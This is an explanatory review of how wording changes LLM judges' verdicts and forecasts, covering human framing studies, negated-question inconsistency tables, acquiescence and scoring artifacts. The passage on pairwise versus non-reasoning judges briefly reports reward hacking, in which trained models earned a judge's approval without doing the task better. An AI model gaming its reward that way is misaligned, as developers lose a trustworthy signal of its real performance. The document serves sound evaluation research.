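# How the description of an outcome changes the judgments and grades of language models

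## How language models grade and forecast, and what it means to describe an outcome differently

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now mark essays, check code, choose between answers that other models have written, and estimate the probability of future events. They judge things from descriptions in words, and most things can be described in more than one way. For example, an exam that 80 per cent of candidates pass is also an exam that 20 per cent fail. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that people often respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so there is some reason to expect them to do the same.

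Researchers disagree about why a model sometimes gives two answers to what looks like one question. Some think the model is faulty, while others suspect noise or a badly built test. Others argue that two wordings seldom convey quite the same information, so a changed answer may be sensible. Much of the dispute depends on the model's task and on exactly how the two descriptions differ.

### Judges and forecasters

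Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, reserve the word "judge" for the model that does the deciding. It receives one piece of text, or two, along with an instruction, and returns a label from a small fixed set. If numerical scores count as labels, this covers nearly every judge in use. A judge that gives marks is a grader. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a set of programming tasks for testing judges, puts the arrangement into a formula:

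J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

In this notation, p is the task, r is the response or responses being judged, q is the instruction that tells the model to act as a judge, and J is the verdict. The symbol ⊕ joins p, r and q into one prompt. Since the model receives a single string of text, a change of wording anywhere in it can in principle alter J. Rewording q while leaving r unchanged tests something different from attaching a remark to r while keeping q fixed.

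The simplest instruction asks for a yes or a no. To answer, a model computes a probability for every possible next word and then picks one, so an evaluator can use the probability of "yes" as a finely graded score instead of the yes/no answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) lists uses of this technique in mathematics, coding and checking whether a generated image matches its prompt.

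With other instructions, the judge gives a score directly. In a template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge reasons step by step and then rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, adds completeness to the criteria and allows no explanation. Both are ordinary ways to ask how good an answer is, but they may rank the same answers differently. In the remaining common format, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, A or B, sometimes with the option of a tie.

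The grading format limits what an experimenter can observe. A yes/no verdict reveals a small shift in the model's judgment only if the shift changes the answer. A score out of 100 can show small shifts, but it also has a good deal of random variation.

Bellibatlu and colleagues note that such judges have replaced human annotators in much of language model evaluation because they are cheap and fast and agree with people well enough. Many benchmark results are therefore totals of a judge's verdicts. Judges also supply the reward when developers train a model on tasks with no answer key. The model writes several answers, the judge scores or compares them, and training reinforces the better ones. Comparing answers takes more computation than scoring them, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Eight answers need eight scores but make 28 pairs, and in *Examining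 Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long. In the same experiments, models trained against a judge that did not reason before its verdict showed severe reward hacking, meaning they learned to earn the judge's approval without doing the task better. If a judge favours certain phrasings, training presumably reinforces those too.

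*RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and feedback to students among the practical uses of single scores. Researchers have also used language models to judge medical text, legal reasoning and financial analysis.

A forecaster is a language model that states the probability of an event. For example, a user asks how likely a certain student is to pass in June, and the model writes "0.7". The number is generated text, like the rest of the output, and need not match any probability inside the model. Nothing in the procedure makes it consistent with the model's answers to related questions, either. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) documented such inconsistencies, in patterns that resemble those of human judgment. Forecasts usually inform decisions, such as which students get extra tuition, so these inconsistencies can affect people.

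### Description invariance

Description invariance is the requirement that a judgment stay the same when the same thing is described differently. It comes from the theory of rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman state it for preferences in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They rank the theory's assumptions by how compelling they are and put invariance, which some authors call extensionality, first. Theorists had questioned other assumptions, such as the one that preferences never run in a circle, but invariance seemed so basic that most of them built it into their notation without stating it. For example, a model that represents a gamble as a list of outcomes and probabilities has no place for the gamble's wording.

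An event's probability should not depend on how one describes the event (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001, *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*). Likewise, a piece of work should get the same mark however one describes it.

Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. Language models have no agreed counterpart to that reflection, so in practice the experimenter decides which descriptions are equivalent. A framing effect is then a systematic change in judgment between descriptions that the experimenter considers equivalent, and anyone who disagrees that they are equivalent can deny that the change is a framing effect.

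Invariance also differs from accuracy. Developers usually validate a judge by checking that its verdicts agree with human ones on average, and Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge can pass this check while its verdicts on individual items flip. Suppose a yes/no judge gets 80 of 100 items right under each of two wordings. If the two sets of twenty errors do not overlap, its verdicts differ on 40 items even though its accuracy is the same. A judge can also be perfectly invariant but inaccurate, if it makes the same errors under every wording.

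### Six ways to redescribe an exam result

The same judgment can require a different word or number when the description changes. Someone who answers "yes" to "Did she pass?" should answer "no" to "Did she fail?". The answer an invariant judge must give depends on the kind of redescription. Six kinds cover most of the experiments, and the table applies each to a student taking an exam.

| Kind | One description | Another description | What invariance demands |
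|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Did the student pass the exam? | Was the student successful in the exam? | The same answer |
| Negation | Did the student pass? | Did the student fail? | The opposite answer |
| Complementary event | How probable is a pass? | How probable is a fail? | Two numbers that sum to 1 |
| Gain or loss | 80 of last year's 100 candidates passed. | 20 of last year's 100 candidates failed. | The same answer to whatever question follows |
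| Whole against parts | How probable is a fail? | How probable is it that the student misses the exam? That the student sits it and falls short? | Parts that sum to the whole |
| Added label or background | The exam script | The same script, marked "second attempt" | The same mark, if the label has no bearing on the quality of the work |

The cleanest test of whether wording changes a judgment uses a paraphrase pair, which is two wordings with the same meaning. One pair in *JudgeSense* consists of the instructions "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Both are yes-or-no questions about an identical statement, and a "yes" means the same thing for each. Such pairs are rarer in ordinary language than one might think. For example, "the student did well" and "the student passed" are not synonyms.

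A negated pair consists of a question and its opposite, which together must cover every case. Some opposites don't. "Is this a good essay?" and "Is this a bad essay?" both deserve a "no" when the essay is middling. Passing and failing cover every case only if the rules count an absent student as a fail. When a pair does cover every case, answering "yes" to both questions is a contradiction, and one we would expect from acquiescence, a tendency to say yes to whatever the question names. Scores can be checked in a similar way. A summary that gets 4 out of 5 for coherence should get 2 out of 5 for incoherence, assuming the scale is symmetrical.

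Complementary events are the forecasting equivalent of a statement and its negation. Exactly one of them must happen, so their probabilities should sum to 1, and any difference from 1 measures the size of the contradiction. Suppose a forecaster gives a student a 0.75 chance of passing and a 0.35 chance of failing, which sum to 1.10. If a school offers extra tuition to everyone whose chance of failing exceeds 30 per cent, this student gets it when the school asks about failing, but not when it asks about passing and subtracts the answer from 1. The sum tests coherence, which means that the stated probabilities fit at least one probability distribution. It does not show which number is less accurate, and a sum of exactly 1 is little evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster that always answers 0.5 also achieves it.

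A valence effect is a tendency to judge favourable outcomes as more likely, or less likely, than the evidence warrants. It can leave the sum of the two answers unchanged. For example, if a forecaster adds 0.1 to the probability of a pass and subtracts 0.1 from the probability of a fail, its answers still sum to 1. Acquiescence would raise both answers and push the sum above 1. Detecting a valence effect requires comparing the answers with the actual results or some other outside standard.

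Gain and loss framings can keep the question the same and change only whether the background facts are stated as gains or as losses. If every candidate either passed or failed, a forecaster who learns that 80 of 100 passed also knows that 20 failed, so both descriptions should lead to the same prediction for the next candidate.

An experimenter can compare a whole event with its parts in two ways. One is to list the parts in a single question ("How probable is it that the student misses the exam, or sits it and falls short?"), which should get the same answer as a question about a plain "fail". The other is to ask about each part separately and add up the answers. If the sum is greater than the answer for the whole event, the judgments are subadditive.

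An added label differs from other changes of description because no rule of logic or grammar makes the descriptions with and without it equivalent. Whether the label should change the answer depends on its relevance to the task. "Second attempt" should not change the mark for an exam script, but it should change a forecast of the student's result, since a student who has failed once may well be more likely to fail again. If adding background changes the answer in an experiment, the change is a framing effect only if the background was irrelevant to the task.

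### The human pattern

The best-known violation of invariance is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students chose between two programmes to fight an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme, the sure option. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22 per cent chose the sure option. Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die,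 so changing the description lowered the share choosing the sure option by fifty percentage points.

Their explanation is that people count outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. And 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths. In a related problem about lung cancer, more respondents favored radiation therapy when they read death rates than when they read the matching survival rates, and the wording affected experienced physicians as much as clinic patients.

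The disease problem is a limited guide to how language models judge, for two reasons. Different people answered its two versions, so no respondent demonstrably contradicted themselves, whereas a researcher can give both versions to the same model. The explanation for the result also depends on attitudes to risk. A model grading an essay doesn't choose between a sure option and a gamble, so if the words "passed" and "failed" change its marks, the cause must be something else.

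Tversky and Kahneman mention two ways a chooser could satisfy invariance. One is to value outcomes and probabilities strictly in proportion. The other is to translate every description into a single standard form before judging it, for instance by turning all death rates into survival rates. People do this effortlessly when they see a tilted plate as round, but they don't do it spontaneously with the options in a choice.

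For probabilities the corresponding work is Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994). Its central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which the theory calls hypotheses, and not to the events themselves. Each hypothesis A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the judged probability that A holds rather than B, when exactly one of them does, as

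P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Swap A and B and the two fractions add up to 1 whatever the supports are. Support theory therefore predicts that people will handle a simple pair such as pass and fail coherently, and by and large they do. The trouble starts with detail. If a hypothesis H divides into two parts H₁ and H₂ that cannot both be true, the theory assumes

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

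Listing the parts of an outcome can only add support for it, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. Asking about each part separately can add still more.

Participants in one experiment put the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58 per cent. Others gave 18 per cent for cancer, 22 per cent for heart attack and 33 per cent for all other natural causes. These three categories cover all natural causes, so their probabilities should sum to 58 per cent, but they sum to 73. The largest of the three is for the leftover category, which names no disease, so vivid examples cannot fully explain the difference.

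The formula shows how large these excesses can get. Suppose a student must be majoring in one of four subjects, with equal evidence for each, and set the support for each subject at 1. If "some other subject" received the full support of the three subjects it covers, each major would get 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent, and the total would be 100. If it received only half that support, each major would get 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent, and the total would be 160. Koehler and colleagues ran this experiment with 115 people, who judged four possible majors from a course the student had taken. All but seven gave totals above 100 per cent. The totals were higher for courses that fitted all four majors, such as statistics, than for courses that fitted none well, such as modern physics. Later work has disputed the mechanism, and *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) derives subadditivity solely from random noise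 in memory.

Listing parts of an outcome can lower the estimate of its probability. Hadjichristidis and colleagues described a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Across this and similar items, the average answer was 56 per cent. It was 57 when the question listed a typical example first ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), but 45 when the example was untypical ("horses or some other types of pets"). The original form of support theory does not allow for that drop. Description invariance, which rules out a shift in either direction, is a safer standard for models because it makes no assumption about what a list brings to mind.

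AI researchers have also given different forecasts depending on how the outcome was described. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The 2022 survey gave 2060 and 2164. The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also placed full automation of labour much later than the automation of all tasks, at 122 years away.

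The 69-year gap may not be purely a framing effect. Although an occupation can be seen as a set of tasks, the two questions were not strictly equivalent. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Respondents may also have read "occupations" as including physical work, or as requiring that employers adopt the machines, although the wording excluded adoption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

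A less famous comparison in the same survey comes closer to a real test. Respondents, split at random, either named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of arriving or gave the probability that it would arrive by a given year. The same beliefs determine the answers to both questions. For the question about tasks, respondents who named years put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

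## The case that a judge swayed by wording is a faulty instrument

People who use a judge's verdicts treat them as facts about the work. If a judge marks 12 per cent of a chatbot's responses as harmful, the developer takes this as a measurement of the chatbot, much as a doctor takes a thermometer reading as a measurement of the patient. If the figure for the same responses rises to 15 per cent when the developer rewords the question, it depends partly on the wording, although the developer wanted to measure only the responses.

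For yes/no verdicts the argument doesn't need the analogy. A judge that answers "yes" to both "Is this harmful?" and "Is this harmless?" about the same response has made an error, whichever answer a human would give. So a judge that contradicts itself on 6 per cent of responses gets at least 3 per cent of its answers wrong, averaged over the two wordings. (A similar argument about forecasts holds that someone whose probabilities don't fit together can end up accepting bets that lose money whatever happens.)

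### Why agreement with people is not enough

Psychologists who design tests check whether two versions meant to be equivalent give the same scores, a property called parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the idea to equivalent wordings of a prompt, and adds the standard result that unreliable scores limit how much validity anyone can demonstrate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends comparing a judge with humans only after it passes a check for consistency across prompts.

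A judge can agree with humans most of the time and still miss most of the errors its users need it to catch. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments. Most of the models accepted over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would still agree with the human experts 91 per cent of the time.

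Averages can hide dependence on wording in the same way. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on yes/no questions about legal, financial and medical cases, with each question phrased in many ways. The models answered 52 to 61 per cent of individual questions correctly. When a case counted only if the model correctly answered every phrasing about both the right category and one wrong category, the scores fell to between 1 and 8 per cent. That standard is severe because it requires at least thirty correct answers per case. The models also answered without reasoning and did little better than chance, so the result is stronger evidence about averages than about good judges.

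Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, argues that the prompt is part of the measuring instrument. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes/no question about each moral theme, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as being about authority. When other researchers asked it to choose from a list of all the themes, it used the authority label far too often. The list gives the model information that a single question doesn't, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether wording alone changes its judgments. But its coding of care stayed stable across the same prompt changes, which suggests that a judge depends most on the prompt when its grasp of the concept is weak.

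Invariance is still only a minimum requirement. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and edited the claims instead of the instructions. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 per cent of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed them after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that should have made a difference.

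### Negated pairs put to 14 judges

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges contradict themselves when asked the opposite question. They tested four OpenAI models, four of Meta's Llama 3 models and six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on four tasks that used existing datasets. The open models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

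| Task | Items | Question | Opposite question | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 answers from TruthfulQA | Is the answer truthful? | Is the answer not truthful? | 25.1% |
| Jailbreak detection | 300 items from JailbreakBench | Did the response provide concrete guidance towards a prohibited goal? | Did the response avoid such guidance? | 25.5% |
| Toxicity | 1,000 texts from Jigsaw | Is the text toxic? | Is the text non-toxic? | 17.6% |
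| Grammar | 1,000 sentences from CoLA | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is the text grammatically incorrect? | 17.0% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developer prohibits. Each judge saw every item under both questions, in separate prompts. It reasoned step by step, wrote a one-sentence rationale and then answered yes or no. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where a model allowed it, which makes the model always choose its most probable next word.

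A pair of answers can come out as yes–no, no–yes, yes–yes or no–no, and the last two are contradictions. Hwang and colleagues define two measures, which simplify as follows if YY and NN are the shares of items with a double yes and a double no:

inconsistency = YY + NN

acquiescence = (share of "yes" over both questions) − 50% = (YY − NN) / 2

A consistent judge says yes to one question in each pair, so its share of yes answers is 50 per cent however many texts are toxic. Leniency doesn't affect the measures either. A judge that calls too few texts toxic, but equally few under both questions, never contradicts itself and scores zero on both measures. By contrast, Jain and colleagues asked for verdicts in one direction only, so their judges may have been lenient about bad feedback without any general tendency to say yes.

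A judge that answered at random would have an inconsistency of 50 per cent, and one that ignored the negation or always gave the same answer would reach 100 per cent. The results for nine of the judges follow.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average inconsistency | Acquiescence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |
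| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
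| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |

Every judge gave contradictory answers on some items. When asked whether a sentence was "correct" and whether it was "incorrect", the smallest Llama gave the same answer to both questions for nine sentences in ten. Larger models were generally much more consistent, but there were exceptions. Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 71 per cent of the toxicity items, compared with 6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version. GPT-5 was no more consistent than the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

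All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the Qwen models were mixed. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that each model family has its own bias. Most of the leanings are small but probably real, since with 3,300 items chance alone would shift the figure for the larger models by about 0.2 points. The smallest Llama's +0.2 could easily be due to chance.

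The judges' leaning toward yes or no depended more on the task than on the model family. With each model's overall leaning subtracted, grammar and toxicity drew about 3 points more yes answers than average, and truthfulness and jailbreak detection about 3 points fewer. The small models account for much of the average inconsistency on each task, but the four OpenAI judges were also most inconsistent on jailbreak detection (9.8 per cent on average) and least inconsistent on toxicity (3.6 per cent). The tasks differ in both subject and how they express the negation, so the results don't show whether jailbreaks are harder to judge or "avoid" is a harder word than "non-toxic".

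### How a small leaning changes a harm rate

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. A judge says yes whenever that is the right answer, but also in 5 per cent of the cases where the right answer is no.

| | Asked "Is this harmful?" | Asked "Is this harmless?" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful responses | 100 yes | 5 yes, 95 no |
| 900 harmless responses | 45 yes, 855 no | 900 yes |
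| Reported harm rate | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Correct verdicts | 955 of 1,000 | 995 of 1,000 |

Either version would pass an ordinary check against human labels, yet one gives a harm rate 50% higher than the other. The judge can wrongly answer yes to "Is this harmful?" for any of the 900 harmless responses, but to "Is this harmless?" for only the 100 harmful ones.

The error can also reverse a comparison. If a second chatbot gives harmful responses 13 per cent of the time and its developer asks the same judge "Is this harmless?", the reported harm rate is 12.35 per cent. The second chatbot then looks safer than the first, whose developer asked "Is this harmful?" and got a rate of 14.5 per cent.

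This imaginary judge has an inconsistency of 5 per cent and an acquiescence of +2.5 points, close to the +2.4 of Llama 3.3 70B. In general, the gap between the two reported rates is YY − NN, which is twice the acquiescence. Over the four tasks together, the gap is nearly 5 points for Llama 3.3 70B and nearly 3 points in the other direction for GPT-5. The smallest Llama gave contradictory answers on about two-thirds of the items, but someone comparing only the totals would hardly notice, because its double yeses and double noes almost cancel and leave a gap of only 0.4 points.

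One reply is that a known bias is easy to remove. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for the rate p that a judge will report on average when the true rate is θ:

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

q₁ is the share of true yes cases that the judge gets right, and q₀ is the share of true no cases it gets right. In the example q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0.95, so asking "Is this harmful?" gives 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05, or 14.5 per cent. Solving for θ recovers the true 10 per cent. The correction works if the developer has enough human labels to estimate q₀ and q₁ for the exact wording in use. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that it can make the bias much worse when the judge is weak and the labelled sample doesn't match the new data. Even a perfect correction fixes only the total, so the 45 harmless responses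 are still labelled harmful. This matters if someone deletes them or trains a model on the verdicts.

### Is the bias a tendency to say yes?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10 per cent for acquiescence in human surveys. Braun asked five models yes/no questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they instead lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

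That conclusion depends on the baseline. Braun compared how often the model answered "no" with how often it chose the second option in a neutral question such as "Valid or void?". But when the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a "no" means "valid", which is the first option.

Braun's counts also allow the comparison that Hwang and colleagues use. A consistent model would answer yes exactly half the time across the "agree" and "disagree" versions of the same 3,394 English questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes 63 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 65 per cent. The Mistral and Google models did so 60 and 64 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-4o 49 per cent. The Llama models therefore lean towards yes and GPT-4o very slightly towards no, as in Hwang and colleagues' results, but the Llama models' lean is far larger here. Part of the reason may be that "Do you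 disagree?" is an awkward question.

Other models tend to answer no. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models moral dilemmas with a proposal such as "They should override the refusal" or "They should not override the refusal". The four small open models disagreed with both versions about three-quarters of the time. Which answer a model favours seems to depend on the model and the question, rather than on a general habit of agreeing.

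### Noise, forced choices, negation and age

A judge can give different answers to the same prompt, so some contradictions would occur without any rewording. Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, and its verdicts disagreed on 0.8 per cent of items, compared with 5.7 per cent when it was asked opposite questions. Noise therefore explains at most about a seventh of its inconsistency. The other 13 judges have no such baseline, so their exact figures are uncertain, but noise could hardly account for rates of 20 per cent or more at temperature 0. Elkins and Chun also found that removing the randomness from the models' output did not reduce the effect. But a judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt might still change its verdict after any trivial edit. Testing whether the negation matters therefore requires rewordings that don't reverse the question,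 like those in *JudgeSense*.

Some contradictions may come from forcing a yes or no on borderline cases. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a response described stealing from a charity by setting up a fake one and soliciting on social media. GPT-5 judged that the response did not provide concrete guidance, because it was too vague, but also that it did not avoid concrete guidance, because it described a specific tactic. A person might also hesitate over this response. Elkins and Chun had people read a sample of the answers in full and found that the binary format had overstated real endorsement by 38 per cent. This makes the judge look less irrational, but it doesn't make the harm rate more trustworthy, because the wording still determines how borderline cases are counted.

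The objection from negation is stronger. A judge that misreads "non-toxic" may still be reliable when asked "Is this toxic?", and its owner can avoid the negated question. Hwang and colleagues' two measures, inconsistency and acquiescence, help identify which fault a judge has. A judge that overlooks the negation answers yes to both questions about a toxic text and no to both about a non-toxic one, so on a balanced set its inconsistency is high and its acquiescence is near zero. The smallest Llama fits this pattern. Qwen 2.5 3B, with an acquiescence of −18 points, looks more like a model that answers no by default, and the researchers saw that habit when they read its answers.

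In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found that many models favour one answer even without negation. They asked 29 models whether short inferences were valid, mostly without letting them reason first. On questions without negation, the small Qwen3 0.6B accepted nearly every valid inference but rejected only 3 per cent of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was almost balanced, accepting 89 per cent of valid inferences and rejecting 87 per cent of invalid ones, so in stronger models the problem seems to arise mainly on negated questions.

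The form of the negation also matters. Opus 4.7 got 78 per cent right when the question began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", and 21 per cent when it began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" invites agreement, so the model's reading of the question may be better than the one the answer key assumes. Hwang and colleagues' truthfulness question ("is the answer not truthful?") is worded similarly, which could explain some of its 25 per cent inconsistency.

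Newer models still have this problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When the models had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated one 52 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 40 per cent of the time. These questions are strange, and a model might take the "not" for a mistake. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models can follow a stated rule for interpreting negation, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every problem correctly.

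Hwang and colleagues' results show a risk for anyone whose instructions contain a negation, such as a rubric that asks whether a response avoids personal attacks. They don't show that every change of wording would move a judge's verdicts by a similar amount.

The age of the judges also limits the study. The newest came out in August 2025, and the smallest were never realistic choices for judging. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger judges are less biased, but still biased. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32 per cent of the verdicts of a small Qwen model, and 12 to 15 per cent of those of the stronger MiniMax models. Swapping answers is different from rewording a question, but these results give little reason to expect newer judges to be fully consistent. The 5.7 per cent figure could be too high or too low for a newer judge, so a developer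 using one would have to run the opposite questions again.

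## The case that most of the measured effect is noise or bad testing

A test of wording requires someone to write two equivalent descriptions, extract a verdict from the model's response to each, and compare the verdicts. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a change in the model's judgment. Even a well-built test will find some disagreement if the model's verdicts vary from run to run. Researchers who stress these problems accept that verdicts often differ between wordings, but they doubt that the wording is usually the cause.

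### Answers that the scorer misreads

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked whether earlier reports of prompt sensitivity reflected the models or the methods used to score their answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instruction, option labels and reply format but kept the question the same. Four models were small and open, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

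The researchers marked the answers in two ways. The first used traditional methods. For multiple-choice questions, this meant log-likelihood scoring, in which the model doesn't write an answer and the evaluator checks which option it gives the highest probability. For open questions, a program extracted the model's answer and compared it with the key. The second way was to show Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and ask whether the two answers matched.

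On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25 per cent, no better than guessing among four options, to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini marked the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of half a point. The wording of a template could cause such low scores under log-likelihood scoring. For example, one template requires a reply in the form "I have chosen option B", so the most probable next word is "I", and the probabilities of the bare letters may be a poor guide to the model's choice.

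The marking method also affected which model ranked highest. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Traditional scoring | Scoring by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
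| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so GPQA's 0.50 still means the ranking changed a good deal. MATH is the exception because its scoring program simplifies algebra and recognises the same answer in different forms. The program for NarrativeQA counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the answer key has "50 years". The improvement isn't explained by newer models either, since switching to a judge cut the standard deviation on reworded prompts from 14 points to 2 for the older Llama 2 7B.

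But these figures are averages, which can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which the researchers read as stability. For the other 27 per cent, whether the answer was right depended on the template. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that share was nearly half.

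One objection to using a judge for the marking is that the judge might be sensitive to wording too. The judge's task was easy in this experiment because it was given the correct answer. It agreed closely with the human markers on most benchmarks, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the ARC-Challenge results. But Hua and colleagues didn't test rewordings of the judge's own instruction. Most judges also have no answer key, for instance when they rate whether a text is toxic or how coherent a summary is. The study therefore gives strong evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates how sensitive question-answering models are to wording, but much weaker evidence that judges are stable.

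Scoring can also distort the results of judges. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave models 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For example, a hypothesis might follow from a premise, contradict it or do neither. They asked about each label twice, once as "the label is X" and once as "the label is not X", so the two probabilities should sum to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average sum was 0.74 when they used the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word, and 1.05 when it wrote its probabilities out. With the first method, the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in 4. With the second, it rejected both in 10 and accepted both in 47. A researcher could conclude that this model leans towards no or towards yes, depending on which method they used.

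This can't explain the contradictions that Hwang and colleagues found when they asked opposite questions, because their judges wrote out a yes or a no. But it is a reason to distrust comparisons between studies that read answers in different ways.

### Pairs that were not equivalent

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the data behind the first version of *JudgeSense*, from April 2026, and rebuilt the benchmark. The original tested nine judges on four tasks, with five instruction templates per task, and scored each judge by the share of paraphrase pairs on which it gave the same verdict. Some of the original's faults created an effect, and others hid one.

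In four of the five templates for the factuality task, the judge was asked whether a response was accurate. In the fifth, it was asked whether the response contained errors, so "yes" meant the response was wrong. A judge that answered both questions correctly therefore had to give opposite answers, which the benchmark counted as inconsistency.

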